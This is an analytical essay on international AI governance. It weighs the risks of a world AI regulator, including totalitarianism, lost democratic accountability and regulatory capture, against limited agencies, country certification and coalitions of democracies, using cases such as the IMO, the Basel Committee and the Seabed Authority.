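Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, as quoted in a later post on Econlib (2008). His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that this is guesswork, and nobody could check a forecast that long. But the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how much his estimate depends on whether separate states survive.

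Rival states may be a weaker safeguard than Caplan supposes. The Kim family has passed down power in North Korea twice, next door to a much richer and freer South Korea. A closed regime can evidently survive alongside rivals for a long time if it accepts poverty.

Supporters of global governance reply that its absence is worse. *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compares Somalia without a government to the Soviet Union under Stalin and claims that the average person suffered more in Somalia. That is hard to accept, given that millions of Soviet citizens died in the famine of the early 1930s alone. The example also supports the case against a world authority, because hundreds of thousands of Somalis escaped to Kenya and Ethiopia, and nobody could escape a failed world government by moving to another country.

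A better reply compares the risks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Fortune that a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of the decade was unacceptable, according to The Indian Express. Someone who believed that the risk was that high and that only a world government could remove it might reasonably accept Caplan's 25% risk over a thousand years. Caplan would probably dispute both beliefs. He argues that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could cause a greater one, and that the history of totalitarianism shows the value of moderation and doing nothing. The disagreement is mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether anything short of a world government could prevent it.

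### Distance from the voters

Even a world authority that never became tyrannical might be beyond the control of the people it governs. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued this in his 1999 essay *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* Dahl took democracy to mean that ordinary citizens control what their government does. He observed that even in established democracies they have little control over foreign policy, because the issues are remote and complicated and leaders settle most of them among themselves. If citizens can't control foreign policy at home, with the help of parties, elections and a national press, they are unlikely to have more control over an international body that has none of these.

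Dahl also argued that a larger political unit can deal with larger problems but gives each citizen a smaller say. Britain's House of Commons has 650 members, or one for roughly every 100,000 people. In a world parliament of the same size, each member would represent more than 12 million.

He concluded that international organisations are systems of bargaining between officials, and that nobody should call them democratic. He did not conclude that countries should leave them. Some may be worth having anyway, but their supporters should count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage.

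Andrew Moravcsik, another American political scientist, answered this kind of argument in articles on the EU and world politics in 2002 and 2004. He wrote that critics compare international bodies with an ideal democracy that exists nowhere. Real democracies put many decisions out of voters' direct reach, such as when they let central banks set interest rates or judges strike down popular laws. They have decent reasons for this, since some work needs expertise, minorities need protection from majorities, and a small, well-organised lobby can otherwise defeat a large public that isn't paying attention. Moravcsik found that the EU acts mostly in areas where national governments also delegate decisions. It has a small budget and no army, and it needs broad agreement among elected governments before it can do much.

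This is a strong reply for some of the work an AI authority would do. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a job for specialists, and few people would want the result decided by a vote. The comparison with a central bank is weaker in other respects. The British Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in the late 1990s and could take it back with an ordinary law. A country that disliked a world authority's decisions would have to persuade the other members or leave the treaty. A central bank also usually has a published inflation target, so the public can see when it misses, but there is no agreed numerical measure of AI safety that would let the public judge an AI authority in the same way.

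Moravcsik's defence also relies on the member governments being elected. IEET notes that between a quarter and a half of the world's people live under some form of authoritarian rule. These people cannot vote out the government that represents them, so they cannot hold the international body accountable through it.

The case for delegation weakens further when a decision is about values. If an authority decided how fast AI could replace workers, or which countries received scarce computing power, it would make choices that voters normally expect politicians to answer for.

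### Fear of AI as a pretext

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks the fear of AI is itself a danger. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure in Christian tradition who deceives and rules the world before its end. Newspapers reported on the lectures from leaked recordings. Thiel argued that a modern Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering peace and safety in exchange for control over science. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, as an example.

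Thiel has also cited Bostrom's essay on the vulnerable world as a sign of where such fears lead. He does not claim that the dangers are imaginary. In a June 2025 New York Times interview, he complained that people treat one-world government as the default answer to every existential risk and forget that a world state would be one too.

The argument does not depend on the theology, because frightened people accept powers they would normally refuse, and governments rarely hand those powers back. The day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties by decree, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

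An ambitious politician can exploit a real danger as easily as an invented one, as Hitler did with the Reichstag fire, so a bad motive is no evidence that the danger is false. It makes more sense to ask whether the powers fit the danger. A requirement that everyone wear a camera would be far more useful to a tyrant than a limit on very large training runs that lapses unless governments renew it.

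Thiel's motives are also open to question. He invests in technology companies, and Palantir sells software to armies and police forces, so he has something to lose from strict regulation. But neither his financial interest nor a regulator's ambition would show that their arguments are wrong.

### The American government's rejection

The United States has made a version of the pretext argument official policy. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the Security Council on 24 September 2025 and rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he argued that broad overregulation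 encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He preferred to rely on free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations.

Kratsios came closest to Thiel's view in New Delhi the following February. He said that "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity," become excuses for bureaucracy and centralisation (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people.

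President Trump repeated the rejection at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, dismissing calls for international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Vanguard, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). In the same speech he urged countries to leave the International Criminal Court (Kelemen, *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*, 2026). The court does not regulate AI, so he appears to object to international authority in general.

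The same speeches also argue for keeping America's lead in AI. *Trump* (2026), from the partisan conservative site RedState, quotes Trump telling the Assembly that whoever wins AI "wins", that the United States leads China "by a lot", and that he intends to keep it that way. Kratsios told the Security Council that Washington wants American AI to be the global "gold standard". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says an executive order on AI exports aims to have other countries adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The administration evidently accepts widely shared standards if they are American.

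Two objections to a world authority are that it would be bad and that it would end the United States' lead in AI. Either can be true without the other. An authority that was completely honest, had a good court of appeal and slowed every developer equally might still end the lead, because rivals would have time to catch up. An authority that took bribes from American companies would be a bad one, but the United States would keep its lead. Only the first objection bears on whether people could trust the authority. The second is a reason for the United States to stay out, and countries that are behind might see it as a reason to join.

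American officials also doubt the danger. Kratsios spoke of "so-called existential risk" and called it an ideological fixation. If he is right, the strongest argument for a central authority fails, however trustworthy that authority might be. But the American refusal could do harm if he is wrong. Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with AI disasters.

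Kratsios's case for local governance has a gap. He said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. He offered their governments American systems to own and run. Owning and running these systems would give Kenya, for instance, more control over how Kenyans use AI, but no say in how a company in California tests its next model.

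Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied to Kratsios in 2025 that the UN's plans were not "top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News report. That fairly described the panel and the Dialogue, but it is a weaker answer to objections about the stronger bodies that some governments have since asked for.

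At the meeting Kratsios addressed, China supported a central role for the UN in AI governance. Russia wanted the UN to coordinate but objected to the Security Council taking up the subject, because it thought Western states had too many seats there and might use them to preserve their technological lead. The United States has the opposite worry, that a global body would take its lead away.

### What applies to a regulator for AI alone

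Kant and Rawls give little reason to fear a regulator with no army and no general power to tax or legislate. Rawls would probably have counted it among the organisations he expected peoples to create. They give more reason to fear a regulator that needs the powers of a state to do its job. Bostrom's surveillance system would require police in every country, and whoever directed them would have much of a despot's power, even if the treaty called the office an agency.

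Caplan's fear is also much weaker while independent countries survive. People could still emigrate, although they would find the same AI rules wherever they went. Having no second system for comparison would still be a serious problem. The damage from lax rules might be visible, but if the rules were too strict, nobody would see the medicine that a forbidden model could have helped to discover, so a mistaken ban might last for decades.

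A treaty could reduce this problem by setting minimum rules and letting countries adopt stricter ones. It could not let countries be more lenient, because developers could then move to those countries. Any world regulator would therefore make it harder to escape its rules by moving to another country.

Dahl's objection may be even stronger against a specialist agency than against a world government. A world federation could at least have an elected parliament, whereas an agency would normally answer to ministers and diplomats, and voters would have trouble finding out what those people had agreed to.

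The pretext argument depends on whether a small office could grow into a large one. A treaty can make that difficult by listing the regulator's powers and requiring every member state to ratify any addition. But the American worry about losing the lead applies to any body that can bind American companies, so a better design would not remove it.

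## The case for limited agencies and coalitions of states

A third group wants something close to a regulator with a short, fixed list of powers. They agree that voluntary promises will not control frontier AI and that some rules must be binding. But they would leave the binding power with national governments, divide it among several bodies, or give it to a group of willing states, rather than create one institution with general authority over AI.

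### An agency that would not license every model

Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). Chesterman is a professor at the National University of Singapore, whose AI institute republished the article, and Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. Both took part in the UN advisory body on AI, but the proposal is their own.

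The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would maintain a shared body of evidence and support common standards for safety tests and incident reports. It would also help governments build up their own regulators and give them a trusted place to exchange information about frontier risks. Chesterman and Hall say it would not be a world government for AI and would not "license every model". That wording leaves room for licensing a few of the most dangerous models, though they don't ask for it.

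As described, the agency would only set standards and host a forum. It would be fairly easy to trust because it would have no licences to sell and countries could ignore its bad advice. A large developer could still draft a test that suited its own equipment, as in the example of the hypothetical licensing office, and many governments might copy the test without noticing the bias.

Chesterman and Hall want a coalition of states to begin the work without waiting for every state to agree. They name Britain, France, Germany, Singapore, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the possible members. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but don't want either to be able to delay the start. If the coalition started without them, most frontier models would be outside the founders' reach.

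Evidence could also be hard to get. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, lists several doubts about such agencies.

Climate scientists have rich data on the atmosphere, whereas AI researchers often need data that companies keep to themselves. Governments also set up the UN's climate panel after almost two decades of joint climate assessments. Chesterman and Hall complain that AI companies resist outside scrutiny, but the agency they propose could overcome that resistance only if its member governments forced the companies to cooperate.

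### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a stronger body, an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than license companies. They modeled it on the international bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, who helped write the report, explains how the organisation would start. A few founding states would create it and use it to agree on minimum standards. Each state would then regulate developers on its territory, and the organisation would check whether the state's rules were strict enough and whether officials enforced them. Certified states would have to ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and might also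 have to stop selling those countries specialised chips. The loss of trade would give countries outside the system a reason to join.

Suppose Canada has a certificate and a developer in Toronto wants to release a model. Canadian officials test the model and decide whether to license it, and a Canadian court hears any appeal. The international reviewers examine the Canadian regulator: its legal powers, its staff, and how often it has refused a licence. If they find that it approves everything, Canada loses its certificate, and customs officers in Japan stop admitting Canadian goods that contain AI.

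This division of work avoids some of the licensing office's problems. A developer has less reason to bribe reviewers who never rule on its model. A firm with a grievance can go to its own country's courts, and voters in a democracy can punish the ministers responsible for a bad regulator.

The penalty would probably work much better against Kenya than against the United States. If American regulators became lax, the other members would have to ban American AI products that their banks and hospitals might depend on, so they would be tempted to decide the American rules were good enough. The founders would also write the first standards, so countries that joined later would have to accept rules they had no part in making or lose trade with the members.

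Trager and his co-authors exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes because they expect it to need a different approach. Excluding it makes agreement easier but leaves much of the race between states outside their proposal.

### Many bodies instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that a regime complex will govern AI, rather than a single institution. A regime complex is a set of overlapping arrangements with different members and tasks, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with one treaty on climate change, another on the ozone layer, a panel that reviews the science, and separate funds that pay for projects.

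The paper gives three reasons why this suits AI. Several jobs need doing at once, and different institutions can do them. Membership can vary with the subject, so every country might share scientific findings while a few with advanced chips negotiate about security. And governments can begin with informal agreements, without waiting years for a treaty.

The prediction has held up fairly well. By late 2026 there were the UN's panel and Dialogue, WAICO in Shanghai, and the American-led Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to Tanner and colleagues. But these overlapping institutions have so far not produced the binding rules that many supporters hoped for.

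In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) welcome the overlap. They compare it to the internet, where data can take another path if one hub fails, and they think governments will learn by trying different approaches side by side. They also admit that engineers had to add security to the internet later. Another weakness of the comparison is that finding a way around an obstacle is useful for an email but dangerous when the obstacle is a safety rule.

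*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examined the history of other international bodies and found more mixed evidence on centralisation. A central body can have great influence. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Centralising also saves money, which matters most to poor countries and civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

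The main drawbacks of wide membership are delay and weak rules. Tariff talks among 19 countries took eight months in 1947, while the trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. Negotiators limited the legal duties in the Paris climate agreement so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Cihon and his co-authors expect a central AI body to face the same choice between strict rules and wide membership.

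They also worry that if one flagship institution collapsed, governments might lose faith in later attempts, and that if it survived without working, it might block something better. They conclude that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of tasks could do good, but that a bad one that nobody could reform might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In 2020 they recommended watching whether the existing bodies filled the gaps by themselves. This advice is sensible if the danger grows slowly, but it would not satisfy anyone who shares MIRI's fears.

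### Shopping for the laxest rules

When several bodies overlap, states and firms can choose which one to use, a practice political scientists call forum shopping. Cihon and his co-authors describe how rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Forum shopping can also help campaigners, as it did those against landmines, who got their ban by moving to a new forum when the old one was slow.

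AI companies may soon have a similar choice. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a self-regulatory body for safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). If the ITU, WAICO and the industry each offered a safety test, a developer could take the easiest one and advertise the result.

Shipping has long had this problem. Owners register ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly for lower taxes and lighter rules, and other countries respond by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports. Governments could likewise refuse AI test results they did not trust. The import ban in the certification plan would have that effect if the countries with large markets agreed on which certificates to accept.

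### A coalition of democracies

A small group of states could agree on strict rules sooner than all 193 UN members could. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2026) prefer a coalition of democracies to either a single state or a body of all states. They wrote the note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They have in mind a joint government project to build AGI, which might become a world government in practice. They call the note work in progress and do not claim that a coalition is the best choice overall.

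Their argument against a single state uses a very simple model. Suppose that at any one time the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian aims. If one leader controls the project, the risk of an attempted dictatorship is 20%. If four leaders would have to collude, and their aims are independent, the probabilities multiply and the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

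A coalition's safety depends on how many leaders would have to collude to abuse its power, and that number may be far smaller than the number of members. If one member of a thirty-country coalition could act alone, the coalition would be no safer than that one country.

Multiplying the leaders' individual risks also gives the wrong answer if a single event could turn them all. Suppose, for illustration, that such an event has a 5% chance of occurring and that the leaders are otherwise independent, as before. With *n* leaders, the risk is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ.

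| Leaders who must collude | Risk if they are independent | Risk with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 5.0% |

A second, third and fourth leader still make the project much safer. After that, the risk stays at about 5% however many countries join.

Several governments can fail from a common cause, as when Germany, Austria, Estonia and Latvia all became dictatorships in 1933 and 1934, during the Great Depression. A war or a major AI attack could persuade many governments to take emergency powers at once. A reader who replied to MacAskill and Hadshar online warned of correlated failures, pointing out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots. One political movement could therefore win power in several member countries. If this is right, a coalition gains more from adding a country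 unlike its members than from adding another close ally.

MacAskill and Hadshar give reasons for not including every state. They doubt that the United States would give up so much power, and fear that pressing for a global democracy might lead it to build AGI alone. They also argue that most of the gain in the diversity of moral views comes well before everyone is represented. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

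They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, only 31% agreed. But many of the countries surveyed, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, hold competitive elections. The survey therefore gives a reason to prefer certain rich allies of the United States, but only a weak reason to prefer democracies in general.

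### The coalition's members and the people outside it

A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), names nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because chipmakers depend on their industries. More countries, including China, could join later on less favorable terms.

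The United States would have enough votes to decide most matters alone, so its leader could misuse that power without other leaders' help. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, would need wider agreement. To guard against Washington seizing the project, the plan would give the leaders of all the founding members access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model.

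The nine founders have roughly 760 million people, less than a tenth of the world's population. Other countries could buy access to the AI and receive a share of the profits if they stopped training their own frontier models. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade. In practice, most of the world would have to follow rules it had no say in, so the plan fails one of the two conditions of fair regulation. The piece concedes that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country.

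Democracy among the members would not protect people in other countries. Britain and France had elected parliaments while they ruled colonies whose people could not vote for them. The 20% model leaves out this danger because it includes only attempts to turn the project into an autocracy. MacAskill and Hadshar do want credible promises to respect other countries' sovereignty, partly because a frightened country might steal the models or attack the data centres.

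The coalition would also regulate a technology that it owned and profited from. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A coalition that only set rules for other developers would avoid this conflict but would not have the control over AGI that Forethought wants.

### OpenAI's support for an American-led body

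In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a possible member, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. He compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the American government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad. It was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept Chinese participation.

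OpenAI has since described the idea in different ways. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Chesterman and Hall thought his proposal better than leaving each country to improvise, but noted that he did not mention the UN. Ruberry reports in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) that on 21 September OpenAI again called on the United States to lead a coalition on standards.

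Including China would bring the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power under one set of rules, which the coalition of democracies would not do at first. But Beijing has little reason to accept American leadership because it has just founded its own organisation. Other countries might also doubt that an American-led body would be strict with American companies, including OpenAI, which proposed it. OpenAI may sincerely want common rules, but they may also suit a company that sells in many countries, so its support is weak evidence that the body would be fair.

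### Where the three views part

Supporters of a central authority, its opponents, and those who prefer limited agencies or coalitions disagree about how a global body would behave once it had power. They dispute whether AI companies could capture it more easily than a national regulator, whether powerful states would use it for their own ends, and how to share votes between countries with very different populations, wealth and computing power. They also disagree about whether anyone could enforce the rules against a state like the United States or China, and whether people could expose a corrupt official or overturn an unjust decision. Their views also rest on different estimates of how dangerous AI will become, and how soon, because that determines how much risk of bad government is worth accepting.

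## Would AI companies capture a world regulator more easily than a national one?

In the invented licensing office, the largest developer wrote the test that kept smaller firms waiting, without needing to bribe anyone. Scholars have studied this kind of capture since at least the 1950s, mostly in American agencies. Much of what they found should also apply to a world regulator. But a world regulator would have more governments to satisfy and fewer people watching it, so it isn't clear whether companies would find it harder or easier to steer.

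### How firms steer a regulator

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few firms can often beat a large public. Suppose a lax testing rule saves three AI developers $100 million each and costs a billion users $1 each. The public loses more than three times what the firms gain. But each firm has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any user will spend an afternoon reading a draft rule to save a dollar.

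George Stigler, another American economist, applied similar reasoning to regulators in 1971. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits from it, for example because the rules keep out new competitors. Politicians supply the rules in return for the industry's votes and money.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991) modeled how a regulator can profit from keeping quiet. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out how cheaply a firm could do its work, and cuts the firm's profit if the agency reports that costs are low. The agency can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds, and the firm will reward its silence up to the value of the secret. If a failed safety test would cost an AI developer $200 million in delays, a tester's silence is worth up to $200 million to the developer. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency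 for reporting evidence that hurts the firm, or by changing the rules so that the secret is worth less.

The reward could be a job instead of money. In 2011 Meredith Attwell Baker, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, voted to let the cable company Comcast take over NBC Universal. A few months later she left to work for Comcast. The prospect of a job can influence officials even without an explicit offer, because they know who might employ them later.

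Regulators may also favour firms because they depend on them for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance turn to experts, and in AI most experts work for large companies with an interest in the answer. According to Just Security, about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in the early 2020s, up from about 20% two decades earlier. A regulator's staff may come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that helping the industry serves the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture.

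### Proving capture

A rule that suits an industry is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. By their standard, a critic must define the public interest in the case, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. A critic of the licensing office would therefore need to describe a better test, show how the office's version favoured the largest developer, and find evidence that the developer wanted that result when it submitted its draft.

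In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to fight the new Interstate Commerce Commission because, he said, it would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney predicted.

Their test may be too strict. According to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they admit that probably no case meets it without controversy, because people disagree about what the public interest is. A regulator can therefore be badly slanted for years without anyone being able to prove it.

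Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call it weak if the regulation still does more good than harm and strong if it no longer does. Suppose an AI testing rule prevents $100 million of damage and costs $60 million to run. If company influence wastes $20 million of the benefit, the rule is still worth having. If it wastes $50 million, the public would be better off without the rule, or with a new regulator. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but their evidence comes mainly from the United States, where courts, newspapers and public consultations help to prevent it.

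They also think that firms now push for weaker rules more often than for rules that keep out competitors. This affects whether one regulator is safer than several.

### Ten regulators or one

Suppose ten countries regulate AI separately, and each regulator has an independent 10% chance of being captured by firms that want lax rules. The probability that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If firms can move to a country with a captured regulator and still sell to the whole world, one such country is enough to undo the other nine countries' work.

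A single world regulator with the same 10% chance of capture would leave firms no haven to move to. But if firms did capture it, no country would have an honest regulator. On these figures, the world regulator would do worse than the ten national ones only if its risk of capture were above 65%.

The result reverses if the leading firms want rules that shut out their rivals. A captured national regulator could protect them only in its own market, so the rivals could still sell in the other nine. To shut rivals out everywhere, the leading firms would have to capture all ten regulators, which has a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, compared with 10% for capturing a world regulator.

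The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Firms can't always move. They need chips, electricity and staff, and other countries can refuse their products. If no firm could move and the ten countries were equally large, captured rules would cover a tenth of the world's people on average under either system, though with one regulator it would be everyone or no one.
- The chances aren't independent, because the same companies lobby every government. If the ten regulators always failed together, the chance of a haven would fall from 65% to 10%, but there would be no honest regulator left when it happened.
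- A captured national regulator may be easier to notice and replace, since people can compare it with nine others.
- A world regulator may not have a 10% chance of capture at all. It would be a bigger prize, so companies would spend more on it, but they would also have to get past more governments and more foreign competitors.

No calculation can supply that last figure. The record of existing international regulators gives some idea of it.

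### Ships, banks and the seabed

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, lets governments choose their own delegates. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, found in a 2018 review of the agency's rules that governments could appoint company employees, who did not have to follow any conflict-of-interest rules. In 2017, the research group InfluenceMap found people who represented business interests in nearly a third of the national delegations at a meeting of the agency's environment committee.

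A private company based in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, one of the largest in the world, and its staff used to speak for the country at the International Maritime Organization. In 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, flew to London to ask for limits on shipping emissions, which threaten his low-lying islands. According to the New York Times, he had to claim his country's seat from the company's staff.

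Even so, the IMO has adopted rules that shipowners found expensive. It cut the permitted sulphur in ship fuel from 2020, and in 2023 it set a goal of net-zero emissions by about 2050. When a vote on emissions rules did not go ahead in 2025, governments had applied the decisive pressure. The shipping industry clearly has unusual access to the IMO, but there is little evidence that it has strongly captured it.

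Large banks seem to have done better with the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. The political scientist Ranjit Lall (2012) compared the committee's aims for its second set of rules, Basel II, with the version it published in 2004. He found that the largest international banks reached the committee while it was still deciding what to change, and that smaller banks and other groups arrived after it had settled the main points. The final rules let large banks use their own risk models to help calculate how much capital they needed. When American regulators tested the new formulas on 26 banks, required capital fell by about 15% overall, and by 26% for the median bank.

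This comes closer to passing Carpenter and Moss's test, because the committee had said it wanted to keep overall capital levels roughly the same, and the banks had lobbied for their own models. But another political scientist, Kevin Young, also studied lobbying of the committee in 2012 and found that banks with good access often failed to get what they wanted. The United States also kept its own, simpler limit on how much its commercial banks could borrow, so the weak world standard did less damage than a binding one that forbade stricter national rules could have.

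The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, and is supposed both to organise the mining and to protect the seabed from it. A private company needs a member state to sponsor it, and the Canadian firm now called The Metals Company found sponsors among small Pacific countries, including Nauru. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the authority had given the company's executives data on valuable areas, some reserved for developing countries. The authority and the company denied wrongdoing.

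In 2021 Nauru, which sponsored The Metals Company's plans to mine the seabed, used a treaty clause to give the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its mining rules. The authority missed the deadline and did not approve a mine. In 2024 its members replaced the secretary-general, whom critics considered too close to the mining companies. The following year the company applied for a permit from the United States, which has never joined the treaty. It would not have needed to do so if it had fully controlled the authority.

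These three cases can't show how common capture is, since people study such international bodies partly in response to complaints. They do suggest that companies can gain influence internationally by speaking through a government, which is difficult to do at home. Just Security notes that some technology companies have already used governments as a kind of proxy. A small country with no AI industry might welcome a developer's offer to pay for its delegation to a world AI regulator, and other delegates might not know who was paying.

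Companies could probably influence a world regulator's technical decisions more easily than a national one's, because few outsiders follow such work. Complete control looks harder because governments and rival firms with other interests would get in the way.

### AI companies in national politics

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies shape what problems officials focus on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, and ten influence over academics, such as through research funding. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. With so few interviews, the study is better evidence of how influence might work than of how often it succeeds.

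Lobbying has grown quickly since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount lobbying the American federal government in the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts their total at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' filings add up to $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

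These sums are small for companies of this size, and they don't show that lobbying changed any decision. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing may not even show whether a company supported or opposed a bill it discussed.

Much more money has gone into elections. Two political networks with ties to AI companies spent $50.7 million on the primaries for the 2026 congressional elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). People linked to OpenAI backed one network, while people linked to Anthropic backed the other, which wanted stricter rules. In one New York district, total spending for and against Alex Bores, who had drafted a state AI law, reached $21.3 million.

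The two networks' spending then fell to about $8.5 million before the general election, as public opposition to the industry's influence grew. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said they would be less likely to back a candidate supported by AI political groups.

Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine safety in which public attention and changes of political leadership altered enforcement, whatever the industry wanted. If that is generally true, a world regulator would lack one of the better protections against capture, because it would have no voters to react to what it did.

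Rivalry between AI companies may provide some protection against capture. American and Chinese developers would both resist rules that favoured the other side, although they might agree on lax ones. Other industries would lobby too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could try to sway a central AI regulator because AI threatens their income. This might weaken the AI companies' influence, but it could also produce rules that protect existing jobs from useful competition.

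### The AI for Good Global Commission

AI companies already have seats on a UN-backed body, the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission. Its members include American executives and one from the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Civil society has no seats, and Stokel-Walker reports that academics have none either. Sonia Livingstone, a child-safety researcher who signed the open letter of protest, argues that local organisations are often the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

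The commission is an advisory body, modelled by the ITU on the Broadband Commission of 2010, so it has no regulatory powers to capture. Its membership matters more for agenda-setting, the channel that Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned most often. A group of presidents and technology executives may well decide that the main problem is too little AI, and a future regulator could adopt that assumption. The commission would be a poor model for a body with real powers unless the ITU changed who sits on it.

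### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and a government agency supervises. Hassabis is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

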